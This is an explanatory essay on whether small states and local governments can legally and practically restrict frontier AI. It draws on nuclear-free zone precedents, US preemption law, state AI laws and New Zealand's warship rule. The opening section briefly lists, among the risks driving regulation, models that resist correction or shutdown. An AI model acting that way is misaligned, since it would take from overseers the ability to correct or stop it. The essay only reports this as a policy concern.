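# Can small states and local governments impose binding restrictions on advanced AI?

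## What a small government can reach

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model is a single program, trained on huge amounts of text and other data, that can write, translate, produce software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable ones. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, but the risks affect every country, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). They are concerned about models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, models that break into computer systems, and models that resist correction or shutdown.

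Governments that host none of these companies may still want to restrict what the companies do. Some are small states, meaning sovereign countries with too little market, military or industrial strength to compel a great power. The usual cutoff is a population of ten million. Others are local jurisdictions, meaning any government below the national level, from a county to a US state. California is a local jurisdiction even though it has more people than most countries.

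A restriction is binding if someone can legally be stopped or penalised for breaking it, so declarations and appeals do not count. By that test, most AI rules outside the two leading countries are weak. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated.

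### Who builds advanced AI and who buys it

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The Chinese figure understates China's investment because much of the money there comes from funds that the state sets up. California alone received $218 billion of the U.S. total, according to The Next Web (2026), which reported on the same survey.

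Spending in 2026 is larger still. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up what five US companies plan to spend on data centres, chips and other equipment. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total, $828 billion, is roughly three times New Zealand's annual economic output.

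Most of that money buys computing power, which developers need for training, the often months-long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both take place in data centres full of specialised chips. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. By its count, five US companies owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

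New Zealand has about 0.15 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *New Zealand* (2026) by BCG, a consultancy that wants the country to build much more. The government has decided that New Zealand should buy AI rather than build it, for reasons given in *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). Training a foundation model, the kind on which others build products, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes data on a scale that large technology companies mostly control. Each additional customer lowers the average cost of supplying a model, which gives large economies a lasting advantage. Officials concluded that local firms would gain more by adapting foreign models to fields where New Zealand already does well, such as farming and health care.

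The economic reasoning is hard to fault, and spending figures since then have strengthened it. It also explains why the government has been reluctant to regulate. MBIE described its approach as light-touch and relied on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law. In late October 2026, days before a general election, New Zealand still had no law specific to AI, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). The six parties with published AI policies agreed that new data centres should bring their own electricity, but disagreed on whether the country needed an AI office or regulator.

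A buyer of AI depends on other people's decisions. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. No government outside the United States had a say in these decisions.

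### Three senses of "binding"

People who ask whether a small government can bind the makers of advanced AI may mean any of three things: whether the rule has legal force, so that officials and courts can act on it; whether the capability holder obeys it; or whether it changes what exists in the world, for example by reducing the number of weapons or keeping a dangerous model from being trained. The capability holder is the state or company that has the restricted technology. Today that is a developer such as OpenAI, and in an earlier dispute it was a nuclear navy.

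Small governments tried all of this during the nuclear age, and three parts of that long record matter for AI. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons, which was its policy for every ship and location. Parliament made the ban law in 1987, and it is still in force.

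Palau, a Pacific island country with fewer than twenty thousand people, adopted a constitution that barred nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of the voters in a referendum approved them. The United States, which then administered the islands under a United Nations trusteeship, wanted military rights there, and Palauans voted on the matter repeatedly.

Local nuclear-free zones are towns, cities and counties that closed themselves to nuclear weapons. The movement grew quickly in Britain after Manchester's 1980 declaration. Most zones relied on declarations, but some American ones had ordinances against weapons work or city contracts with weapons makers.

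New Zealand's case shows that the three senses do not always go together. American warships stopped calling in 1985, when the ban was only government policy, so the navy was in effect observing it two years before it became law. The Act of 1987 added legal force and made the policy much harder for a later government to drop quietly. Neither the policy nor the Act removed a warhead from the American arsenal, and the navy kept sailing the same ships to other countries' ports. This is called displacement, meaning that an activity stops in one place but continues in another. A ban can still have a wider effect if other governments copy it, which scholars call norm diffusion, but that effect comes from the number of governments and not from the force of any one law.

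A restriction on AI can be legally binding without changing what any developer does. If a country where nobody trains advanced models bans training them, the ban has full legal force, but every developer already complies and none has to change its plans.

### Five points of control

To impose a binding restriction, a government needs a point of control, meaning something it can physically or legally refuse. For advanced AI, five are worth distinguishing: land and power for data centres, developers on the government's own territory, the sale and use of AI, the government's own purchases, and exports of the things developers need.

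Most local governments' leverage over advanced AI comes from land and electricity. The largest AI data centres draw more than 1,000 megawatts, which Epoch AI compares to San Diego's power use, and they can't be hidden or run without a site, permits and a grid connection. A local refusal binds the company that wants to build and the utility that would supply it, but not anyone a few miles away. In October 2025, the town council of New Carlisle, a small town in Indiana, voted 4–0 against a data centre proposed for more than 1,000 acres just outside the town limits. The vote was only a resolution, because the county decides the zoning there (Parrott, *New Carlisle council opposes second data center nearby*, 2025). Even a council with zoning power can lose it to an overriding state or national law, which is called preemption.

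A company refused permission in one county can usually look for another. Moving is easier for AI than for older kinds of computing, because training jobs and many long AI tasks tolerate delay and the computers need not be near the user. BCG presents this as an opportunity for New Zealand, but it is equally an opportunity for any place willing to accept a project that New Zealand has refused. After a refusal, residents can also keep using AI models that run elsewhere. For example, Gee's *Who gains from Southland's massive new AI data centre?* reports that Datagrid has consent for a planned 280-megawatt data centre near Invercargill, which would use about 6 percent of the country's electricity, and that it intends to send the output overseas by undersea cable. New Zealand organisations get their computing from other places, including Microsoft and Amazon centres in Auckland. If the council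 had refused Datagrid, it would have stopped the data centre without affecting any New Zealander's access to AI.

The few governments with AI developers on their territory have a much stronger point of control. If a company has its head office, staff and bank accounts there, the government can inspect it, fine it or take it to court, and can act before a model is released. Schwab and colleagues write that a government without such developers has to govern models made "by companies it cannot license or tax". France and Canada are in between. Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both are estimated to fall below the computing threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier developers, Senate Bill 53, which is 10²⁶ operations for one model. Rules on local developers don't affect rivals elsewhere, and a regulated company may move its training or, at greater cost, itself.

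Most countries could regulate the sale and use of AI models. These rules would bind local sellers and users, especially businesses, which regulators can find and penalize. A local sales ban would not eliminate the model or prevent its sale elsewhere. How easily people in the country could still get it would depend on how it is distributed.

Many advanced models run on the developer's computers and answer over the internet, so customs officers have nothing to stop at the border. The government can order the company to turn away local users. The company can do this roughly, based on the location of their internet connections, but users who route their connections through another country will get past. A company with no office or income in the country may ignore the order, and then the government has to tell its own internet providers to block the service. Anthropic's suspension in June shows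 that a developer can still shut out everyone at once when its own government insists, but a small state making the same demand would have far less leverage.

An open-weight model has no such switch. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Brookings notes that Chinese companies release models close to the frontier at very little cost to the user. A government can penalise a bank or a hospital that openly runs a forbidden copy, but it cannot recall the copies and will not usually learn about private ones. This may be part of the reason that the prohibitions Schwab and colleagues collected target what a person or firm does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Rules on use can be enforced only after somebody has misused the system.

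A government needs less power to restrict its own purchases than to restrict anything else. Like any customer, a ministry or a city can decline to buy a product, and it can write conditions into its contracts. These restrictions bind its own agencies and the suppliers who want its business, but not private buyers. New Zealand's public service is a customer of the Microsoft and Amazon data centres in Auckland, so the government would have some standing to set terms, but a supplier that dislikes them can give up the account, which is very small.

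A small government's reach ends at its border, except that it can affect AI training abroad by restricting a domestic company's exports of something developers cannot get elsewhere. The clearest example is the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Brookings lists other such goods from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including optics and the fast memory that AI chips need. It advises those governments against using these goods as leverage, because their countries rely on American processors, models and cloud services, and because US export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Withholding an input also does nothing about the chips that developers have already installed. The larger difficulty is that hardly any small government has such an input to withhold.

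### The same ban in four places

Suppose that New Zealand, the Netherlands, California and the town of New Carlisle each ban anyone from training an AI model within their territory if the training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is California's threshold. Assume that each has the legal power to do this. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is slightly too big to be a small state by the usual cutoff.

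| Government | What it has | What the ban would stop today | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | About 0.15% of world data-centre capacity, no frontier developer | No training run that is publicly known | Use of foreign models, and all inference in local data centres |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | An Amazon data centre of about 1,037 megawatts, used by Anthropic, just east of the town | Nothing, because the site is outside the town | Training and inference at the Amazon site |
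| California | Head offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none of the five largest AI data centres | Large training runs on computers inside the state | Runs in Texas, Tennessee or Indiana that staff in California direct |
| The Netherlands | ASML, no frontier developer | No training run that is publicly known | ASML's sales to the chipmakers that supply every large developer |

New Carlisle sits beside the second-largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list but could not restrict it, since the county developed that industrial area. Putting the site inside the town limits would not have solved the problem. The same chips can train models or answer users' requests, so the operator could keep using the building for requests, and the town would have to find out which of the two it was doing.

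The wording of a training ban matters more for California than for any other jurisdiction in the table. The developers' engineers work there, but Epoch AI finds that the big data centers are concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, so a ban on training "within the territory" would miss much of what those engineers do. If the rule also covered anyone who directs a training run from California, it would reach several of the leading developers at once, at least until they moved the people involved. The wording hardly matters for the Netherlands, because its influence over advanced AI comes from the machines it exports, which a rule about domestic training would not cover.

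New Zealand's row may soon be filled. In July 2026 Sharon AI, which rents out computing power, signed a five-year, US$1.32 billion contract to serve an unnamed global AI laboratory from data centres in New Zealand (Mitchell, *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ*, 2026). The first revenue is due in the first half of 2027. It is not publicly known whether the customer plans to train models there or only run them.

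Datagrid's Southland site would be large enough for either. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, imply the equivalent of nearly 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips per megawatt. A 280-megawatt site might have 200 megawatts left for chips after cooling and other overheads, enough for the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in training. By this rough calculation, the site would pass 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

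A New Zealand ban that stopped nothing in December 2026 could block a paying customer within a few years. Because no such customer has signed, the ban would be easiest to pass now, but nobody could yet point to anything it had prevented.

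## Legal power under a national government

The comparison of four training bans assumed that each government had the legal power to pass one. New Zealand mostly does, because no legislature sits above its Parliament. The Netherlands would have to make its ban comply with European Union law. California is subject to Congress, and New Carlisle to both Congress and the Indiana legislature, so a higher government could cancel either ban before it stopped anyone. A state or town that wants to restrict AI therefore has to consider first what higher governments allow. The American case matters most because the United States has most of the developers and many state and local attempts to restrict them.

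### How higher law displaces lower law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law the "supreme Law of the Land", so a state or local law that interferes with it is preempted and has no effect. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, and Nevins's 1990 law student study, *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, describes two grounds for doing so. Congress may have meant to occupy a whole field, leaving no room for local rules. Or the local law may conflict with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the local law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

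Courts are usually reluctant to infer preemption when a local law protects health or safety, which are traditional local responsibilities. If a court wrongly lets a local law stand, Congress can pass a statute that overrides it.

Whether federal law overrides a state law can depend on the state's stated reason for passing it. The Atomic Energy Act reserves radiation safety for federal regulators but lets states regulate nuclear plants for other purposes. California barred new nuclear plants until there was adequate storage for their waste. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because its stated purpose was economic, since plants without storage could become very expensive to run. A moratorium justified by radiation safety would have failed.

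States also face a constitutional limit when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts have concluded from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. Companies often add the argument that a state is regulating conduct beyond its borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of those pigs live in other states.

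### Oakland's nuclear-free ordinance

On November 8, 1988, 57 percent of voters in Oakland, California, approved Measure T. The ordinance banned the production of nuclear weapons and their components in the city, nuclear reactors, and the storage or reprocessing of hazardous radioactive material. Anyone moving nuclear weapons or hazardous radioactive material through Oakland had to give advance notice. The city could not invest in or buy from companies that did nuclear weapons work unless it had no reasonable alternative. Existing weapons work had to end within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989). The rules applied to any "person", which the ordinance defined to include government agencies, with no exception for the federal government.

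More than 160 American cities and counties had declared themselves nuclear-free by then, and few of these declarations had caused anyone difficulty. Chicago's ordinance exempted the federal government, and when the city surveyed more than 300 local firms with federal work, it found none that worked on nuclear weapons. Oakland was different because it was near the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and several naval bases, and a third of the Navy's nuclear-powered surface warships had their home port in the same county.

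Most of Oakland's politicians had not supported its nuclear-free zone measure, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy*, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce it. The Justice Department sued on September 6, in the first federal suit against a local nuclear-free zone. It argued that Oakland was interfering with national defense, particularly with the Navy's ability to supply and repair ships that operated across the Pacific.

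The district court ruled for the government on August 23, 1990, without a trial. It held that the Constitution gives the power to provide for the common defense to the federal government alone, which invalidated the bans on weapons work and on contracts with weapons makers. It also held that the Atomic Energy Act and a federal law on transporting hazardous materials preempted the safety and transport rules. The judge accepted that the ordinance would actually interfere little with defense, but he thought it so sweeping that a conflict with federal power was unavoidable. Two minor provisions survived, one on the city's investments in US Treasury securities and one requiring signs at the city boundary. Oakland did not appeal.

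Nevins thought, with some reason, that the Oakland case could have gone the other way. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts had upheld a Cambridge regulation against testing, storing or transporting certain chemical warfare agents in the city. It found the effect on national defense speculative and indirect, because the military could have its testing done elsewhere. The Oakland judge distinguished the two rules, writing that Cambridge had passed a narrow health regulation, while Oakland had expressed general disapproval of nuclear weapons and was trying to change federal policy.

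Cambridge won partly because its ban stopped so little. Oakland was much harder for the Navy to avoid, and Nevins suggests that this may have made the court more willing to rule against the city. A local ban can therefore be easier to defend in court when the banned activity can move elsewhere, although that also makes the ban less effective.

Oakland Wiki's *Measure T* reports that Oakland's city council reaffirmed the measure in 1992 as far as the law allowed, and that in 2013 a contractor for a planned city surveillance center turned out to be in violation of it. The purchasing rule therefore still mattered more than twenty years after a federal court had declared it invalid. This is presumably partly because someone has to go to court each time to stop a city from applying such a rule, and a company that loses one contract may not bother to sue.

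### Purchasing rules can fail too

Massachusetts tried to use its purchasing power against Burma's military government with a 1996 law that generally barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business there. Some of those companies could still compete for contracts, but the state added a 10 percent penalty to their bids, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)* (2006). Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma, and a trade association then sued the state.

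In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Massachusetts's sanctions on companies doing business with Burma. The Court held that federal law overrode the state's sanctions even though Congress had never said it meant to do so. Congress had let the president tighten or lift federal sanctions as Burma's conduct changed, and had limited which companies and investments they covered. Massachusetts applied fixed penalties to a wider group, which left the president with less to bargain with.

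The ruling was narrow because it depended on the federal Burma law. The Court did not decide whether a state may boycott companies over a foreign matter on which Congress has not acted. FPRI's *Foreign Affairs, Federalism, and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) criticized the ruling for leaving other states and cities room to pursue their own foreign policies.

Ordinary purchasing decisions are legally safer. In 1993 Oakland endorsed a union boycott of the *Oakland Tribune*, withdrew its advertising and canceled 13 subscriptions. *Oakland boycott newspaper over union actions upheld*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the newspaper's owner argued this amounted to regulation, and a federal appeals court disagreed. A city that refuses an AI product because it would be unsafe in city offices is acting as a customer, much as Oakland did. A city that refuses to buy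 anything from any company that trains advanced models anywhere is closer to Massachusetts, although there is currently no federal statute on AI training for its policy to conflict with.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI, but no federal statute does so, which explains much of the federal government's AI strategy. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order that tries to stop them in several other ways (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

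The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list were to lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider whether they could make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

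Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. He directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law against deception preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

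None of this repealed any state laws, and states kept passing new ones. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination" required developers and users of AI systems that help decide on mortgages, college admissions or jobs to take steps against biased results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, the first time the administration had gone to court against a state's AI rules.

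The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because companies could avoid unintended differences between groups only by taking race and sex into account, and because the state's law exempted systems meant to increase diversity. It did not claim in its announcement that federal law preempted Colorado's. The equal protection argument works against anti-discrimination rules but would not work against a ban on large training runs, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

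No judge ruled on the question for the 2024 law. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law will require companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavorable decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, describes the replacement and notes that people are still fighting over what remains.

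It is unclear how much the lawsuit achieved, because industry had been attacking the 2024 law since it passed and the state had already delayed it. But the federal government got most of what it wanted without winning anything in court, which matters for a small state legislature weighing its chances. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July, after its repeal, the law was at the center of a new federal proposal against state AI laws.

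Minnesota has so far kept its ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images out of pictures of clothed people. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support in August (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves the free speech question open, so it gives other states only limited assurance about similar bans.

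### Can a president override state law without Congress?

The argument that President Trump can override at least some state AI laws relies on powers he already has. Federal regulations override state law when Congress has given an agency authority over the subject, and the administration hopes to find that authority in the statutes behind the FCC and the FTC. Presidential policy has sometimes overridden state law without a statute. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements that President Clinton had reached with Germany and other countries. Government lawyers could make a similar argument from Trump's order, which describes AI as a race against foreign adversaries. The Oakland judge also did not need a specific statute for the main part of the ruling.

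Opponents reply that an executive order is an instruction to the president's own staff. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Opponents also have a useful Supreme Court precedent from 2008. President George W. Bush had told state courts to honor an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row, and the justices held that his instruction did not bind Texas.

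The opponents have the better argument about most AI laws. The 2003 ruling relied on signed agreements with foreign governments, and Trump's order cites none. The commissions' authority over AI models is untested at best. Agencies can set only the grant conditions that Congress has allowed, and the order itself limits the broadband penalty to what federal law permits. Trump's request for a bill suggests that the White House knows it needs one. A state rule that hampered the military's own use of AI would be more likely to be struck down, for the same reasons that Oakland's ordinance was.

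### What Congress has tried

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, interpreted the moratorium as also covering local restrictions and taxes on AI data centers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The next serious attempt was narrower. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the preemption applied to laws on AI development, so states would presumably have kept more freedom over how people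 use AI. In return, the leading developers would have had to undergo an audit twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

For a government that wants to restrict advanced AI, the worst power to lose is the power to regulate its development. A three-year pause would be short for most technologies, but in AI it could cover several generations of models.

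By December, however, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would set federal minimums that states could exceed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. One is a revised bill from Trahan, co-author of the June draft. As of December 5, 2026, none had become law, and no federal statute expressly preempted state AI laws in general.

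### States against their own towns

State legislatures, as well as Congress, can override an American town's laws, and the town has much weaker protection against the state because local governments get their powers from it. Many states grant cities "home rule", a general right to run their own affairs, but the legislature can usually take back control of a particular subject.

The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counted 12 bills in nine states as of late April 2026 that would limit local power over AI. The center opposes most such bills. Five would create a "right to compute", three would restrict dealings with foreign-run AI, and two, in Illinois and New Hampshire, would bar local AI regulation outright. Four of the 12, including the New Hampshire bill, had failed, and two were moving forward.

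The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first right-to-compute law. It requires restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. US courts apply a similar test to laws restricting speech, and few laws pass it. The Act covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, and it applies to counties, cities and towns as well as to the state. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted its own version in August 2025, and most of the five right-to-compute bills follow that version.

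Supporters of computational liberty regard computers as tools that people have a basic right to own and use. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* denies that this approach leaves AI unregulated, because it includes risk management where AI runs critical infrastructure. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, argued in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that the right "ends when there are legitimate government reasons for regulating access to AI". Zellers blamed technology companies, saying they find it too hard to follow what every town is doing.

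Not every state has gone so far. Arizona only stops local governments from restricting what people do with computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Such a rule would not affect a data center.

### A town drafts three rules

Suppose a small town in Montana drafts three ordinances. The first bans training an AI model in the town with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is a zoning rule against data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts. The third bars the town from buying AI services unless an independent evaluator has tested the model for safety.

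The training ban is the most legally vulnerable, because of state law. A developer would challenge it under Montana's Right to Compute Act, and the town would have to prove that the ban was necessary. It could hardly do so when the company could run the same computation in the next county without changing the risk to the world, including the town. The ease of moving the work elsewhere, which helped Cambridge, would count against a town in Montana.

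Federal law is less of a problem for now because no statute occupies the field of AI training. The town should still exempt federal agencies and their contractors, and should justify the ban by local effects. An ordinance that called for a halt to American AI development would invite comparison with Oakland. The limit on burdening interstate commerce probably would not defeat the ban, since the ban treats local and outside companies alike and does little more than require developers to locate elsewhere.

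The zoning rule has a better chance, because Montana's Act lists nuisances from data centers, such as noise, among the compelling interests. But the town would have to explain why it needed a ban when a noise limit or a minimum distance from houses might be enough. It would be wiser to pass those first. The Act does not rule out every refusal of a data center, but it makes a blanket ban difficult to defend.

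Federal preemption and Commerce Clause objections are weak here, as long as the rule doesn't favor local owners. Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The town could still limit its own power by contract. When Oakland agreed to let a developer build a shipping terminal on an old army base, the agreement locked in the local regulations in force at signing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Oakland Bulk & Oversized Terminal, LLC v. City of Oakland*. The city later tried to keep coal out of the terminal and lost in court. If a town signs such an agreement with a data center company, a later ordinance may not apply to the one site the town cares about.

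The purchasing rule is the safest of the three. It does not restrict anybody's private use of a computer, so the Right to Compute Act should not apply, and the commerce limit gives a government wide freedom when it acts as a customer. State bidding law may require the town to accept the lowest responsible bid, but the town can handle that by including the evaluation in the purchase specification. Crosby would become relevant if Congress passed its own rules on evaluations and gave a federal agency discretion over them. The town's legal position would be weaker if it excluded companies for training large models elsewhere, because it would then be using its contracts to influence conduct unrelated to the product.

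The answers change with the law above the town:

| Rule | In a state without a right to compute | If the June 2026 draft had passed | If the 2025 moratorium had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Probably valid, if the state lets towns regulate the subject | Probably void for three years | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Zoning ban | Valid in most places as ordinary land-use control | Probably unaffected | Probably unenforceable for ten years |
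| Purchasing rule | Valid, subject to bidding law | Probably unaffected, if it concerns only the product | Uncertain |

The town should also pass the training ban, the zoning rules and the purchasing rules as separate ordinances, so that a court can strike down the ban without striking down the others. Oakland put weapons work, transport, reactors, investments and purchasing into a single measure, and the judge counted its breadth against it.

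## Enforcing a ban without the other side's help: New Zealand's ships rule

A government that can legally ban something still has to detect violations. This was unusually hard for New Zealand because the navy it most wanted to restrict, that of the United States, would not say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. The US policy of neither confirming nor denying their presence works only if the navy applies it to every ship. If the navy announced that some ships carried none, observers could infer that the others did. An American captain therefore could not tell New Zealand that a ship had no nuclear weapons, even when that was true and would have let the ship in.

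### The 1987 Act

The rule is in sections 9 to 11 of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*. Section 9 covers visits by foreign warships to New Zealand's internal waters, which include its ports. The Prime Minister may approve a visit only if "satisfied" that the ship will not be carrying any nuclear explosive device when it enters. Section 10 applies the same test to foreign military aircraft landing in New Zealand.

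This wording puts the burden of proof on the visitor. Under section 9, the government can turn a ship away if it doubts that the ship is free of nuclear weapons, without accusing anyone or inspecting the ship. If Parliament had simply banned ships with nuclear weapons, the government would have needed some reason to think that a particular ship was carrying them.

The Prime Minister must also consider all relevant information, including advice on New Zealand's strategic and security interests. Those interests can be a reason to refuse a ship without nuclear weapons, but they cannot justify approving a visit that fails the nuclear test, because the Act has no exception for important allies.

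Section 11 is simpler. It bars any ship that runs wholly or partly on nuclear power, and the Prime Minister has no discretion to let one in. Applying it takes little judgment because navies generally publish how their ships are powered.

The US Navy uses reactors only in submarines and aircraft carriers, and it says that its only nuclear weapons at sea are now on ballistic missile submarines. Under section 11, New Zealand would turn those submarines away because they are nuclear-powered, whatever weapons they carried. Section 9 therefore matters only for the navy's surface ships.

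The Act has large exemptions. It does not limit transit through international straits or innocent passage, the right under international law to sail peacefully through another country's territorial sea. It also exempts ships and aircraft in distress. A nuclear-armed destroyer may therefore pass along New Zealand's coast, as long as it keeps moving and does not enter a port.

Foreign warships and their crews also keep their immunities under international law. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make, possess, station or test nuclear weapons in New Zealand. Carrying one on internal waters is also an offence, although a foreign crew could presumably claim immunity. The Act sets no penalty for entering port without approval, so in practice the government can refuse a warship entry but cannot punish it. Refusal has been enough because warships ask first, and a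 friendly navy has little to gain from making a goodwill visit without permission.

### The *Buchanan*

The most famous refusal, of the USS *Buchanan*, came two years before the Act. David Lange's Labour government won office in July 1984 with a promise to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Late that year the United States asked to send the *Buchanan*, a guided-missile destroyer that had entered service in 1962. American officials thought a ship that old might attract little political attention, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*.

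New Zealand's officials advised that the ship was "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed, according to Toby Manhire's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’* (The Spinoff, 2024). The government refused it entry anyway on February 4, 1985, and the United States soon withdrew its security guarantee.

Richard Armitage, who dealt with New Zealand for the Reagan administration, still found the decision mystifying decades later. He told The Spinoff that anyone in New Zealand's military could have explained that a ship of that age was very unlikely to carry nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Palmer, who was Lange's deputy, replied that the advice was "inherently ambiguous, because it confirmed the neither confirm nor deny policy". Lange later recalled that near-certainty was no longer enough. Whatever the ship carried, he said, "its arrival in New Zealand would be seen as a surrender". He had hoped the Americans would offer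 a ship that raised less doubt.

If the only aim was to keep warheads out of Auckland, Armitage was probably right about this ship. But the government was also setting the terms for every later visit. American surface ships in general still carried tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in battle) in 1985, so officials could not infer from the fleet as a whole whether the *Buchanan* did. They had to guess from its age and type. If the government had accepted that guess, it would have struggled to reject a slightly weaker one the next time, and the public could not have checked either guess.

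Lange's explanation also shows how political such a decision can be. Parliament later wrote the word "satisfied" into law without specifying how sure a Prime Minister had to be. Another leader could have read the same advice on the *Buchanan* and approved the visit.

### How officials assess a ship

Some of the ministry's working papers are public. In response to an information request, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2022) released its advice on visits by Indian, American, Chinese and Canadian forces. As of 2017, the ministry received about six requests a year from foreign warships.

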